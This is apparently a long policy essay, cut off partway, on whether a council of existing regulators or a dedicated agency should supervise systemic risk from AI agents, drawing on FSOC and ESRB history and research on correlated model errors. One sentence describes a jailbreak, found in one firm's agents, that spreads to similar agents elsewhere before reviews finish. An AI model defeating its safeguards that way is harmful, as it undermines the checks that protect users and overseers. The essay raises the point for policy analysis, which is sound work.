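# A council of existing regulators or a dedicated agency: who should supervise systemic risk from AI agents?

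## What would a systemic AI supervisor do, and what forms could it take?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments, ordering goods or changing software, with little human involvement in each step. When many agents share the same technology or act on one another's output, they create systemic risk, which is the risk that failures spread or coincide until a whole system stops working, not just one firm or product. A systemic AI supervisor would be a public body that watches and limits that risk. None exists yet, but finance has comparable bodies, most of them set up in the years after the 2008 crisis. The debate over AI is largely about whether to copy them by bringing existing regulators together or to build a new agency for AI alone.

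Finance also has some of the better figures on how widely agents are used. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices the conduct of British financial firms, ran the survey behind *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents to the full survey use agents to support decisions that stay under human control, 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% allow conditional autonomy and 2% allow broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited, so most of the risk lies ahead. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

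### How acceptable agents fail together

Agents that each pass their tests can still fail together. They may run on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same mistakes at the same time. One agent's output may also be the next agent's input, so an error can spread from one to the other.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the shared-model case in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in possible answers and the price serves as the crowd's estimate. Such markets work because the traders' mistakes are independent and partly cancel out. Begin and colleagues filled theirs with ten copies of one small language model and found a correlation of about 0.70 between the errors of any two copies. For N traders whose errors have a pairwise correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent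 forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten traders with a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent traders. Adding copies hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Markets with forty copies were about as accurate as markets with five, and neither beat a single copy working alone. Mixing two model families raised the equivalent number of independent traders to about 2.3.

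Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, the training step that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. This step is meant to improve each model individually, but it also made the copies more alike, raising the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of models. However, these models were small, and the questions were designed to catch common misconceptions, which may inflate the result.

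Hiring gives an example outside finance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random from the set, around 20% got none. Someone would have to look at all the employers' records to see this.

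Part of that 20% is surely legitimate, since the simulated employers share a job description and competent human recruiters would also reject some of the same people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, without any real dependence between them, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline one picks. Kim and colleagues guard against this in part by counting only the cases where both models are wrong. In those cases, pairs from a leaderboard of 71 models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. Unrelated models could still choose the same wrong answer if it is a tempting one. The cause of shared errors matters less to a supervisor than to a statistician,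 because agents that fail on the same day do the same damage whatever the cause. But it matters a good deal for the remedy, because making firms use different models achieves little if those models would all fail on the same hard case.

When errors spread from agent to agent, the number to watch is how many further failures each failure causes on average. If it is below one, the cascade dies out. At 0.5, a single initial failure leads to two in total, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. Above one, the cascade can spread through much of the network. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds a threshold of this kind in a mathematical model of a fleet of agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They also find that agents that defer to one another more under stress begin to move together even if no two of them run on the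 same AI model, so the usual remedy of diversifying models would not prevent this. None of their parameters comes from a real deployment, so the results show what kinds of failure are possible but not how likely they are.

An individual firm has little reason to fix any of this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Even a conscientious firm would struggle to see the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) follows the supply chain from the developer of a model, through the companies that adapt it, to the business that uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it is used, and the business using it may not know those weaknesses, so no one in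 the chain has all the information.

### From sound firms to a stable system

Microprudential supervision aims to keep individual firms sound, while macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. For example, a bank that sells a falling asset is protecting itself, so its microprudential supervisor has no reason to object. But if every bank sells at once, the price collapses and causes firms that were sound the day before to fail.

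Before 2008, supervision was mostly microprudential, meaning that officials examined institutions one at a time. Many of these institutions were exposed to the same American mortgages, but the officials had no duty to add up the positions. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, gives the example of the insurer AIG. It had ties to much of the financial system, most of them invisible even to the firms that dealt with it. When AIG got into difficulty, those firms rushed to close their positions. Governments concluded that somebody had to be responsible for looking across firms and markets. In 2010, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board. Britain put the Bank of England's Financial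 Policy Committee into law in 2012.

Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI governance is still largely microprudential, because capability tests and AI companies' safety policies each assess one model or one release. As an example of what they miss, Mehta describes a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) that someone finds in one company's agents and that works on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its internal review.

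### The supervisor's tasks

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 describes its committee's work as "identifying, monitoring and taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks". For AI agents, this work consists of four tasks.

1. Collect data across sectors: which models the agents in banks, hospitals and power companies run on, what those agents may do without approval, and which other agents they deal with.
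2. Detect a build-up, such as a growing share of payment agents that depend on one model. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets track the effective number of independent forecasters as a routine indicator, and something similar might work elsewhere.
3. Decide whether the build-up warrants action, usually before any harm has occurred and while firms are still profiting from it.
4. Get someone to act, for instance by making firms keep a second model in reserve, capping how fast agents may transact, or halting a class of agents altogether.

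A well-informed supervisor can still fail at the last task. Mehta treats the gap between discovering a risk and acting on it as a separate problem, and most of the disagreement over what form the supervisor should take is about how to close that gap.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible, and that only advance limits on shared dependence can reduce it. This follows from their assumption that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. That assumption is plausible for an irrevocable payment but less so for a slow procurement decision. If they are even roughly right, a supervisor needs to influence which models firms choose and what they permit agents to do well before an emergency.

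### Four forms and four tests

A council consists mainly of the heads of existing authorities, who keep their own powers. It acts mainly by issuing formal recommendations, which recipients may decline. Sometimes recipients have a duty to "comply or explain", which means they must either follow the recommendation or give reasons for not doing so. The American and European bodies are broadly of this type, though the American one also has some stronger powers.

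A committee with a power of direction can issue legally binding instructions to other public bodies. The Bank of England's committee has this power within set limits. It still works through existing regulators, so its instructions can reach only the firms and activities those regulators have legal power over, known as their perimeter.

A dedicated agency would be a new public authority with its own staff, budget and legal powers over AI. It could deal with model providers, the companies that develop the models on which others build agents, without going through another regulator.

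A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities brokers. Mehta discusses a related form, the "regulatory market" that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023. Private regulators would compete to oversee AI developers, while the government would license the regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve.

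Four tests help to compare these forms:

- Binding authority is the power to compel, as opposed to ask. It matters whom the body can compel, since an order to a regulator helps little if that regulator has no hold over the firm causing the trouble.
- Speed is the time from the first usable sign of danger to a measure that changes what agents do. A quick warning followed by a year of consultation counts as slow.
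- Expertise covers both AI systems and the sectors in which they operate. Someone who understands why a model fails may have no idea what happens in a hospital when it does.
- Turf conflicts are disputes between public bodies over who is in charge. The term also takes in the gaps that open when each body supposes the matter belongs to another.

### Where the financial analogy is weakest

Most of the evidence on these forms comes from finance, and some of it will not carry over, partly because of AI's speed. Mehta contrasts the multi-year cycles of banking with AI capabilities that double within weeks to a few quarters, and the agents themselves act faster still. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. According to the news site teiss, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor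 for financial stability, has said that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. Finance has already had similar problems with flash crashes, sudden price collapses that automated trading can set off, like the one in American stock index futures on 6 May 2010. Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices have so far recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered, but they worry that AI could spread the same dynamics beyond high-frequency traders.

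Agents also cross more sectors. The members of a financial council all regulate finance, whereas agents in recruitment, medicine and software maintenance can depend on one model while their regulators have never had a reason to meet. Failures can also spread between sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues describe how an AI failure in a power grid or telecoms network could paralyse digital payments and so cause a financial crisis. Ordinary software from a single supplier has already caused widespread disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines around the world. The companies that develop AI are mostly outside the remit of financial supervisors, and most of those that serve Europe are based elsewhere.

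The hardest gap to close seems to be the lack of an agreed measure comparable to bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Supervisors can set a required capital ratio, check that banks meet it and raise it when danger builds. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why agents have no equivalent. First, capital and losses are both measured in money, whereas an agent may leak records, misdirect funds and break a rule in one session, and there is no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit. Second, a pound of capital covers a pound of loss wherever it arises, but hours of human review cannot replace the ability to undo an action. Third, capital makes good a loss afterwards, which does not help when the harm cannot be undone, as with stolen data.

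Mehta has nonetheless proposed a substitute, "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A powerful model with no outside connections would score close to zero. That seems right only while the model stays unconnected, so Mehta adds a minimum score for reach and a fresh calculation whenever the connections change. This is a sensible start, but the scores are estimates relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems at the time, and no regulator has adopted them. For now, an AI supervisor would have to defend each intervention as a judgement, which firms and fellow regulators find much easier to contest than a bank supervisor's evidence that a bank has breached a ratio.

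## What has the US council of financial regulators been able to do?

Financial supervisors also have to defend some interventions as judgements, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has found this hard. Congress created the council in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the financial crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports that some observers wanted a dedicated regulator for systemic risk. Lawmakers settled on a council of existing regulators instead, and the United States now faces the same choice for AI.

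### Ten votes and a veto

FSOC has ten voting members and five nonvoting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council and has one vote. The heads of eight federal financial regulators also vote. Four of these regulators supervise banks or credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. The other four are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Because the states regulate insurance, the tenth vote goes to an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. The nonvoting members are three state regulators and the directors of two Treasury offices, one for insurance and one for financial research.

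Boards or commissions lead several of these regulators and make their rules by majority vote. Some have seats reserved by law for both parties. Only the chair votes at FSOC, and the other commissioners have no right to attend. An agency head's vote on the council therefore does not commit the agency to anything.

The council's main power is designation, a formal decision that a firm is systemically important and so falls under stricter supervision. Designation requires two-thirds of the council's ten votes, which means at least seven, including the Secretary's. The Secretary alone can therefore block a designation, as can any four members. Removing a designation requires the same majority, including the Secretary, so in theory four members who think a firm is still dangerous can keep it under supervision. This protection is weaker than it seems, because the President picks the Secretary and,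 over time, the other agency heads.

FSOC had the equivalent of only 36 full-time employees of its own and a budget of $11 million in the 2024 fiscal year. It has approved a budget of $9.3 million for 2027, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). It relies on its members' staff and on the Office of Financial Research, which gathers data for the council and can compel firms to supply it. The Treasury's plans for the 2026 fiscal year would cut that office from 196 employees to 72. An AI council would need similar power to collect data, since each member would know only about the agents in its own sector.

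### What it can order and what it can only recommend

FSOC cannot itself impose requirements on any firm, market or product. After it designates a firm, the Federal Reserve writes and enforces the rules. FSOC's 2023 guidance sets out the two legal grounds for designating a nonbank firm: the firm's financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or the nature, scale or interconnectedness of its activities could.

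The council can also designate market utilities, the systems through which other firms make payments and settle trades. For these utilities, it comes close to being able to direct other agencies. If the Federal Reserve thinks that the SEC or the CFTC has set weak standards for a utility, it can ask FSOC to prescribe standards that the agency must impose. FSOC must again approve them by a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary. It needs only a simple majority to make either agency take enforcement action that the Federal Reserve has recommended.

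The Congressional Research Service's account of the council's main powers, and of how often it has used them, comes to this:

| Power | Effect | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a nonbank financial firm | The Federal Reserve supervises the firm under stricter rules | Four firms, none since 2014 |
| Designate a market utility | The utility's regulator applies stricter risk standards | Eight utilities, all in 2012 |
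| Find that a very large bank gravely threatens stability | The Federal Reserve may restrict the bank's business | Never |
| Set aside a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The rule stops applying | Never |
| Formally recommend stricter rules to a regulator | The regulator may decline | Once, in 2012 |
| Recommend legislation to Congress | Congress may ignore it | Rarely, and Congress has not acted |

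None of these powers applies to the companies that develop AI models. The Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to look for risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace", so it may study how far banks depend on a few models, but it can designate only financial firms. By law, a designated company must be "primarily engaged in financial activities", according to the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, the council of inspectors general who audit the member agencies. A model provider would fail this test even if it sold to every bank in the country.

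### The one formal recommendation

Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers risky activities rather than risky firms. When FSOC concludes that an activity could spread financial trouble, it asks for public comment and then recommends stricter standards to the regulator in charge. Under this "comply or explain" process, the regulator has 90 days to adopt the standards, or similar ones, or to explain in writing why it will not. If no regulator has authority over the activity, FSOC can only ask Congress for a law. That would probably be its only option for addressing the conduct of model providers.

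The council has used the procedure once. In November 2012 it proposed reforms to money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and are treated by many investors like bank accounts. The SEC regulates these funds. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the SEC's chair asked the council to act because a majority of the commissioners would not vote for reform. The SEC later adopted new rules.

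So a council can help to break a deadlock inside a member agency. But the conditions in this case were unusually good, because the agency's head wanted the reform and the agency plainly had the power to make it. The case offers little evidence about what happens when a regulator's head is opposed, and it is hard to know from a single example how much the council's pressure contributed.

FSOC makes informal recommendations far more often, especially in its annual reports. In most of these, it asks agencies to keep watching a problem or continue what they are already doing. Some have had results. In 2020, for example, the council published proposals on capital requirements for the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and their regulator adopted them.

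### Four firms designated, none left

FSOC issued its rule on designating firms in April 2012. Its first guidance set out three stages. Staff first narrowed a broad group of companies using six simple numerical measures. They then studied the remaining firms more closely and consulted their regulators. Finally, they collected information from the firms themselves. The council could then propose a designation, hear the firm's objections and vote. The first designations came fifteen months after the rule and about three years after the Act.

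| Firm | Designated | Designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurer) | 9 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 |
| GE Capital (lender) | 9 July 2013 | 29 June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial (insurer) | 20 September 2013 | 17 October 2018 |
| MetLife (insurer) | 19 December 2014 | 30 March 2016, by court ruling |

MetLife sued over its designation and won, even though the Dodd-Frank Act allows a court to consider only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the government. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links the court's opinion to two analyses that FSOC now proposes to make before it designates a firm: a comparison of costs and benefits, and an estimate of how likely the firm is to get into serious difficulty.

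A supervisor of AI agents would find both analyses harder than FSOC does. Insurers have long histories of losses, and economists can at least estimate what their failures cost. AI agents have almost no such history, and Nagaraj and Lee's point that agents' harms have no common unit applies directly to cost-benefit analysis. A law creating an AI supervisor could make both analyses somewhat easier by stating what evidence is enough. Otherwise, the first company the supervisor singles out will probably ask a court to decide.

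The council voted to release the other three firms. GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. Before its release, it sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganised. Prudential is much less convincing evidence, because its total assets grew between its designation and its release. FSOC published a 66-page explanation but blacked out much of the evidence, and some of what remained suggested that Prudential's business had changed little.

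None of the four operated under the stricter rules that designation was supposed to bring. The Federal Reserve proposed such rules but never completed them, partly because it struggled to adapt bank regulation to insurers. If designation made GE Capital safer, it did so because the company expected stricter regulation and wanted to escape it.

There is no public record that FSOC has begun to consider any firm for designation since 2014. CIGFO found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for the committee to discuss. CIGFO accepted this because two other committees were meeting regularly to monitor risks, and suggested that FSOC change the charter.

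The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations for the empty list. There may be no dangerous nonbank firms left, FSOC's members may doubt that designation helps, or the power may have proved politically unusable. The first is hard to reconcile with the growth of the largest firms since 2018, though Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, argued in 2019 that designation had encouraged companies to reduce their risks. The third has more support. Because FSOC had designated only four firms, each could argue that it had been singled out among its competitors. Three of the four were insurers, and FSOC dropped the idea of designating asset managers after objections from the industry and, reportedly, the SEC.

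An AI supervisor that designated one or two model providers would face the same complaint about competitors. It could avoid some of that complaint by covering every company above a fixed size, as American law does with large banks. However, it would be difficult to find a measure of size that tracks the danger from agents.

### The eight market utilities

FSOC's other list, of market utilities, has caused little dispute. In 2012 it designated eight, including the systems that settle large dollar payments and foreign exchange trades, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers of shares, options and futures. All eight are still on the list. The House of Representatives passed a bill in the 2017–2018 Congress that would have abolished FSOC's power to designate both utilities and firms, but it did not become law.

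The Congressional Research Service attributes the calm to how little designation changed for the utilities. They kept their existing regulators, and the new standards concerned risk management, which those regulators already covered. They also gained benefits, including access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. A designated insurer, by contrast, got a second regulator, whose background was in banking, and received no obvious benefit.

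Designation for AI would therefore go more smoothly where a company already has a regulator that understands it. Banks and clearing houses that deploy agents have one, but most model providers do not. A supervisor could still offer companies a benefit, such as one set of tests that every sectoral regulator accepts.

The law on market utilities also lets FSOC designate payment, clearing and settlement activities, as well as the systems that carry them out, but FSOC has never designated an activity. If agents came to handle a large share of payments, the power to designate activities might be the council's best legal authority over them. It would cover the payments but not the underlying model, and various types of financial institution are exempt.

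### Guidance that changes with the administration

FSOC has rewritten its approach to designating firms at each recent change of party in the White House. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it made designation a last resort. It would first try an "activities-based approach", which means regulating a risky practice wherever it occurs instead of placing particular firms under stricter supervision. Before designating a firm, it would also have to compare costs and benefits, estimate the firm's likelihood of distress, and offer the firm an "off-ramp", an account of what it could do to be released. In 2023, under the Biden administration, FSOC removed all of these requirements except the off-ramp as "unwarranted hurdles".

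On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to its earlier approach to designating nonbank financial companies. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the proposal, would also replace the 2023 framework for how the council identifies and assesses risks. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, FSOC would for the first time consider "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when it looks for risks to financial stability, so that regulation itself could count as a source of risk.

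The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, praised a "more transparent and tailored" framework in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, objected in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that the council would erode its own authority over insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders and private credit firms.

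The proposal is not yet final, as far as the public record shows. Comments closed on 14 May. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) records that members heard a summary of the comments and would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". The Treasury's account of the next meeting, on 29 September, does not mention it. The 2023 guidance therefore seems to remain in force, although the council has voted to replace it.

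The case for regulating activities is stronger for AI agents than for insurers. If a thousand small firms run their purchasing on the same model, the risk comes from that shared practice, and designating any one firm as systemically important would not address it. But FSOC can only make recommendations about activities, so putting them first means, in effect, relying on a weaker power than designation. The Congressional Research Service finds that regulators have adopted almost no activities-based rules against systemic risk since 2019.

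The council's position on climate change, like its guidance, has shifted between administrations. Mnuchin reportedly told Congress in 2019 that climate change was outside FSOC's remit. His successor, Janet Yellen, made it a priority, with a report and two committees, but the council disbanded both committees under Scott Bessent in September 2025. Cybersecurity has stayed on the agenda under every administration. Whether work on AI agents would last may therefore depend largely on whether the parties see them as a technical hazard or a political cause.

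### Two readings of fifteen years

The Congressional Research Service gives a favourable and an unfavourable account of this record and does not choose between them. In the favourable account, FSOC has kept regulators' attention on financial stability and allowed them to issue official warnings jointly. Its members have rarely disagreed in public, it costs little, and it is in place to coordinate the response to a future crisis. Its limited impact may even be a good sign, since such a council would attract attention mainly in a disaster.

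Critics say that FSOC has done little and that its later members have undone much of what it did. It decides by consensus, which is slow and tends to produce whatever the most reluctant member will accept. Its annual reports run to hundreds of pages and mention so many threats that they prioritise none. The 2022 report, for instance, had a box on page 38 about the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred, largely because of interest rates.

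That example looks a little better in hindsight than it is, because a report that lists nearly every threat is bound to include the one that materialises. Even so, it suggests that better monitoring would not have been enough. The council had identified the right danger, and its members supervised the banks concerned and had the legal power to intervene. But nothing seems to have obliged them to act on the warning, which is the gap between discovery and action that Mehta describes for AI.

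Regulators have also done some of their most important joint work outside the council. Since 2020, smaller groups of FSOC's members have met separately to deal with stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value), disruption in the market for government debt and, again, money market funds. The council's 2021 annual report highlighted all three topics but made no recommendations on the first two. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fifteen members may be too many. A council for AI agents would have to add regulators of health, energy, transport and communications, so it would probably do its main work in small groups too. That need not be a weakness if someone notices when a problem spreads beyond the group handling it.

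The absence of open conflict may mean that the council has improved cooperation, as Congress hoped. It may also mean that the Treasury has gained influence over agencies that Congress designed to be independent, or that presidents appoint like-minded people. In the last two cases, the council's ten votes would represent fewer than ten independent opinions, as with forecasters who share a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that "groupthink" could hide emerging threats.

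### What FSOC has done about AI

In its December 2023 annual report, FSOC took up AI as a possible danger to the financial system. Some regulators, including the SEC, were already scrutinising how firms used the technology (Insurance Journal, 2023). Two years later, the emphasis had moved to adoption. The minutes of FSOC's meeting on 11 December 2025 record the creation of four working groups, one of them on AI (FSOC, 2025). According to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, this group was to find valuable uses of AI for the agencies and support discussion with industry about responsible adoption. Its job also includes monitoring risks.

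At the same meeting, Bessent announced a series of discussions between regulators, financial firms and technology companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes the series as a search for "the highest-value AI use cases". FSOC and the Treasury's AI office held four of the discussions between March and May 2026.

Some of the participants' requests bear directly on systemic risk. At the first roundtable, on 4 March, they suggested common standards for how agents from different firms interact, and confidential reporting of incidents without punishment (U.S. Treasury, 2026). At the second, on 7 April, some proposed a shared environment in which firms could test AI tools under a range of simulated market conditions (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Such tests might reveal whether agents that behave well individually all sell at the same moment.

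The third roundtable, on 27 April, dealt with cybersecurity and risk management. U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports complaints that suppliers may add AI to their products without telling the banks that use them. Banks also have little control over their suppliers' suppliers. Participants wanted regulators to help develop a common vocabulary for agentic AI, which would be needed to count agents across firms.

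The last discussion, on 19 May, was the one on financial stability, but the readout in U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) deals mostly with growth, jobs and international competition. Its most important passage for agents covers a speech by Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a voting member of FSOC. Gould said that the expectations in regulators' recently revised guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they rely on were not intended to apply to generative or agentic AI. Participants asked regulators to start discussing who is liable when agents buy and sell.

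There may be good reasons to leave agents out of guidance that regulators wrote for more conventional models, but something else then has to cover them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies. The gap in the guidance looks like a case for section 120, because the agencies already have authority over the banks that deploy agents. However, the heads of those agencies sit on the council, and its chair, who in practice sets the agenda, has made AI adoption a priority.

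Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs FSOC's office, went further in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, arguing that outdated regulation can make firms reluctant to innovate and that this reluctance can itself threaten financial stability. Her argument is sound for cyberattacks, since a bank that cannot use AI to defend itself is more exposed to attackers who use it. But it does not address shared dependence, which grows as more firms adopt the same few models.

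The Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, wants regulators to enforce existing law better before they add to it. But even it warned, in its June 2026 letter *Considerations for FSOC on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, that relying on a few suppliers could let weaknesses spread between institutions. It asked FSOC to review gaps in current rules, create a permanent forum on AI and cyber resilience, and develop a plan to keep the agencies from issuing conflicting requirements.

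FSOC has not yet responded with its own recommendations. Its members heard a report on the working group and the four roundtables in July 2026, and the Treasury's account of the September meeting lists no proposal on AI. By then, staff had begun planning the 2026 annual report, which would be a natural place for such a proposal. The Treasury has said the roundtables will inform recommendations "to address barriers to innovation", so these are more likely to loosen rules that slow the use of agents than to limit how many firms depend on the same model.

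## How far do the European Systemic Risk Board's warnings reach?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in January 2011 and had made 30 formal recommendations by the end of 2024, while FSOC has made one in its history. The ESRB cannot designate firms or give orders, so it has to rely on persuasion. That makes it a good test of what a council can achieve without binding powers. Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on an AI council of this kind.

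Much of the evidence comes from the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a High-Level Group of four people. All four held senior posts in the ESRB or the European Central Bank (ECB), so their account is informed but hardly neutral. One of them, Stephen Cecchetti, also co-wrote the scientific advisers' report on AI.

### Who sits on the board

The ESRB's General Board brings together 78 institutions. They include the central banks and financial supervisors of the EU and other European Economic Area countries, the ECB, the European Commission, and the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets). Only 37 members vote, most of them governors of national central banks. The voters also include the chair and two vice-chairs of the Advisory Scientific Committee, whose members are mainly academics. An AI council could give computer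 scientists votes in the same way.

The board usually decides by consensus but can vote by majority, so no member has a veto like the US Treasury Secretary's over designations. The ECB's president chairs the board by law, and ECB staff prepare a note on risks for it every quarter. The High-Level Group thought these close ties give the board credibility but can leave outsiders unsure whether a message comes from the board or the ECB.

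The board issues a warning when it finds a significant systemic risk, and a recommendation when it also wants someone to act. It had issued four sets of warnings by the end of 2024. Three were about housing, and the other, in September 2022, was a general warning about the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### From recommendation to grade

A recommendation goes through six steps:

1. The secretariat drafts a risk assessment each quarter. Working groups and a technical committee of members' staff discuss it before the General Board does.
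2. If the General Board thinks a risk needs a remedy, it adopts a recommendation that names the addressees and sets deadlines. It can address the EU as a whole, member states, the Commission, the European Supervisory Authorities and national authorities, but not companies.
3. The board decides case by case whether to publish. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page gives the reason for doing so, which is that publicity can encourage compliance.
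4. Under the "act or explain" rule, addressees report what they have done, or justify doing nothing, to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission.
5. Experts from the member institutions discuss the replies with the addressees and grade them. An addressee that did nothing for a good reason gets the grade "inaction sufficiently explained".
6. The General Board approves the compliance report and publishes it.

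The High-Level Group added up the grades for the 24 recommendations that the board had assessed by late 2024. Recipients had complied fully in 61% of cases, largely in 16% and partly in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they had not acted but had explained why. The board had found only one jurisdiction non-compliant, over a recommendation on margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The calculation counts every grade for every addressee equally, and a recommendation can have between one and 90 addressees. A recommendation that asks dozens of authorities for something easy can therefore outweigh one that asks a single powerful body for something hard. The graders also work for institutions that receive recommendations, which may make them lenient. One reply in five amounted to a refusal that the board accepted.

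### Housing

In September 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about weaknesses in their housing markets. It warned five more in June 2019 and another five in December 2021. According to the High-Level Group, the warnings led all 18 to tighten their policies, mostly by requiring banks to hold more capital or by limiting how much people could borrow.

Later assessments found these measures adequate in eight countries and inadequate in ten. The board then issued formal recommendations to eight of the ten, starting in 2019, three years after the first warnings. It postponed its decision on the other two, Bulgaria and Croatia, to early 2025.

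This is probably the ESRB's best case. Every country it warned did something, even though limits on mortgages are unpopular. But more than half did too little, and it is hard to know how much any of them would have done without a warning, since national authorities could see the same house prices. Those authorities also already had suitable tools, such as capital buffers they could raise. If a council warned today that too many payment agents depended on one model, most of the authorities it addressed would have no equivalent tool.

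### Cyber incidents

On 2 December 2021 the ESRB recommended that the three European Supervisory Authorities prepare a joint response to cyber incidents large enough to threaten the financial system, and identify the legal and practical obstacles to doing so. The authorities set up the resulting pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework in January 2025. It links them with the ESRB, the ECB, national central banks and national supervisors.

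The ESRB's annual report for 2025 gives the final grade as "largely compliant". The assessors were concerned about resources and about whether the framework would be ready on time and develop quickly enough afterwards. The framework's first test came in April 2025, when a blackout left more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal without electricity for up to ten hours. Its alert system worked, although the blackout was not caused by a cyberattack.

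Of the three cases, this one is the most relevant to AI agents, because it involved a technical danger that crosses borders quickly and that no single authority could handle. The ESRB noticed that nobody was in charge of coordination and got existing bodies to take it on. This took three years, and the recommendation was not the only cause, since the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law of December 2022 on financial firms' technology risks, also provides for such a coordination framework. The recommendation also did not require anyone to give up power or impose costs on an industry.

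### Stablecoins

The ESRB met much more resistance to the recommendation it adopted on 25 September 2025 and published on 20 October. It concerns stablecoins issued jointly by a company in the EU and one outside it. The companies present their tokens as interchangeable, but each holds its reserves under its own country's rules. In a panic, holders around the world would have reason to redeem their tokens from the EU company, because EU law protects them better, and that company's reserves might not be enough. Foreign authorities might also stop reserves from leaving their country.

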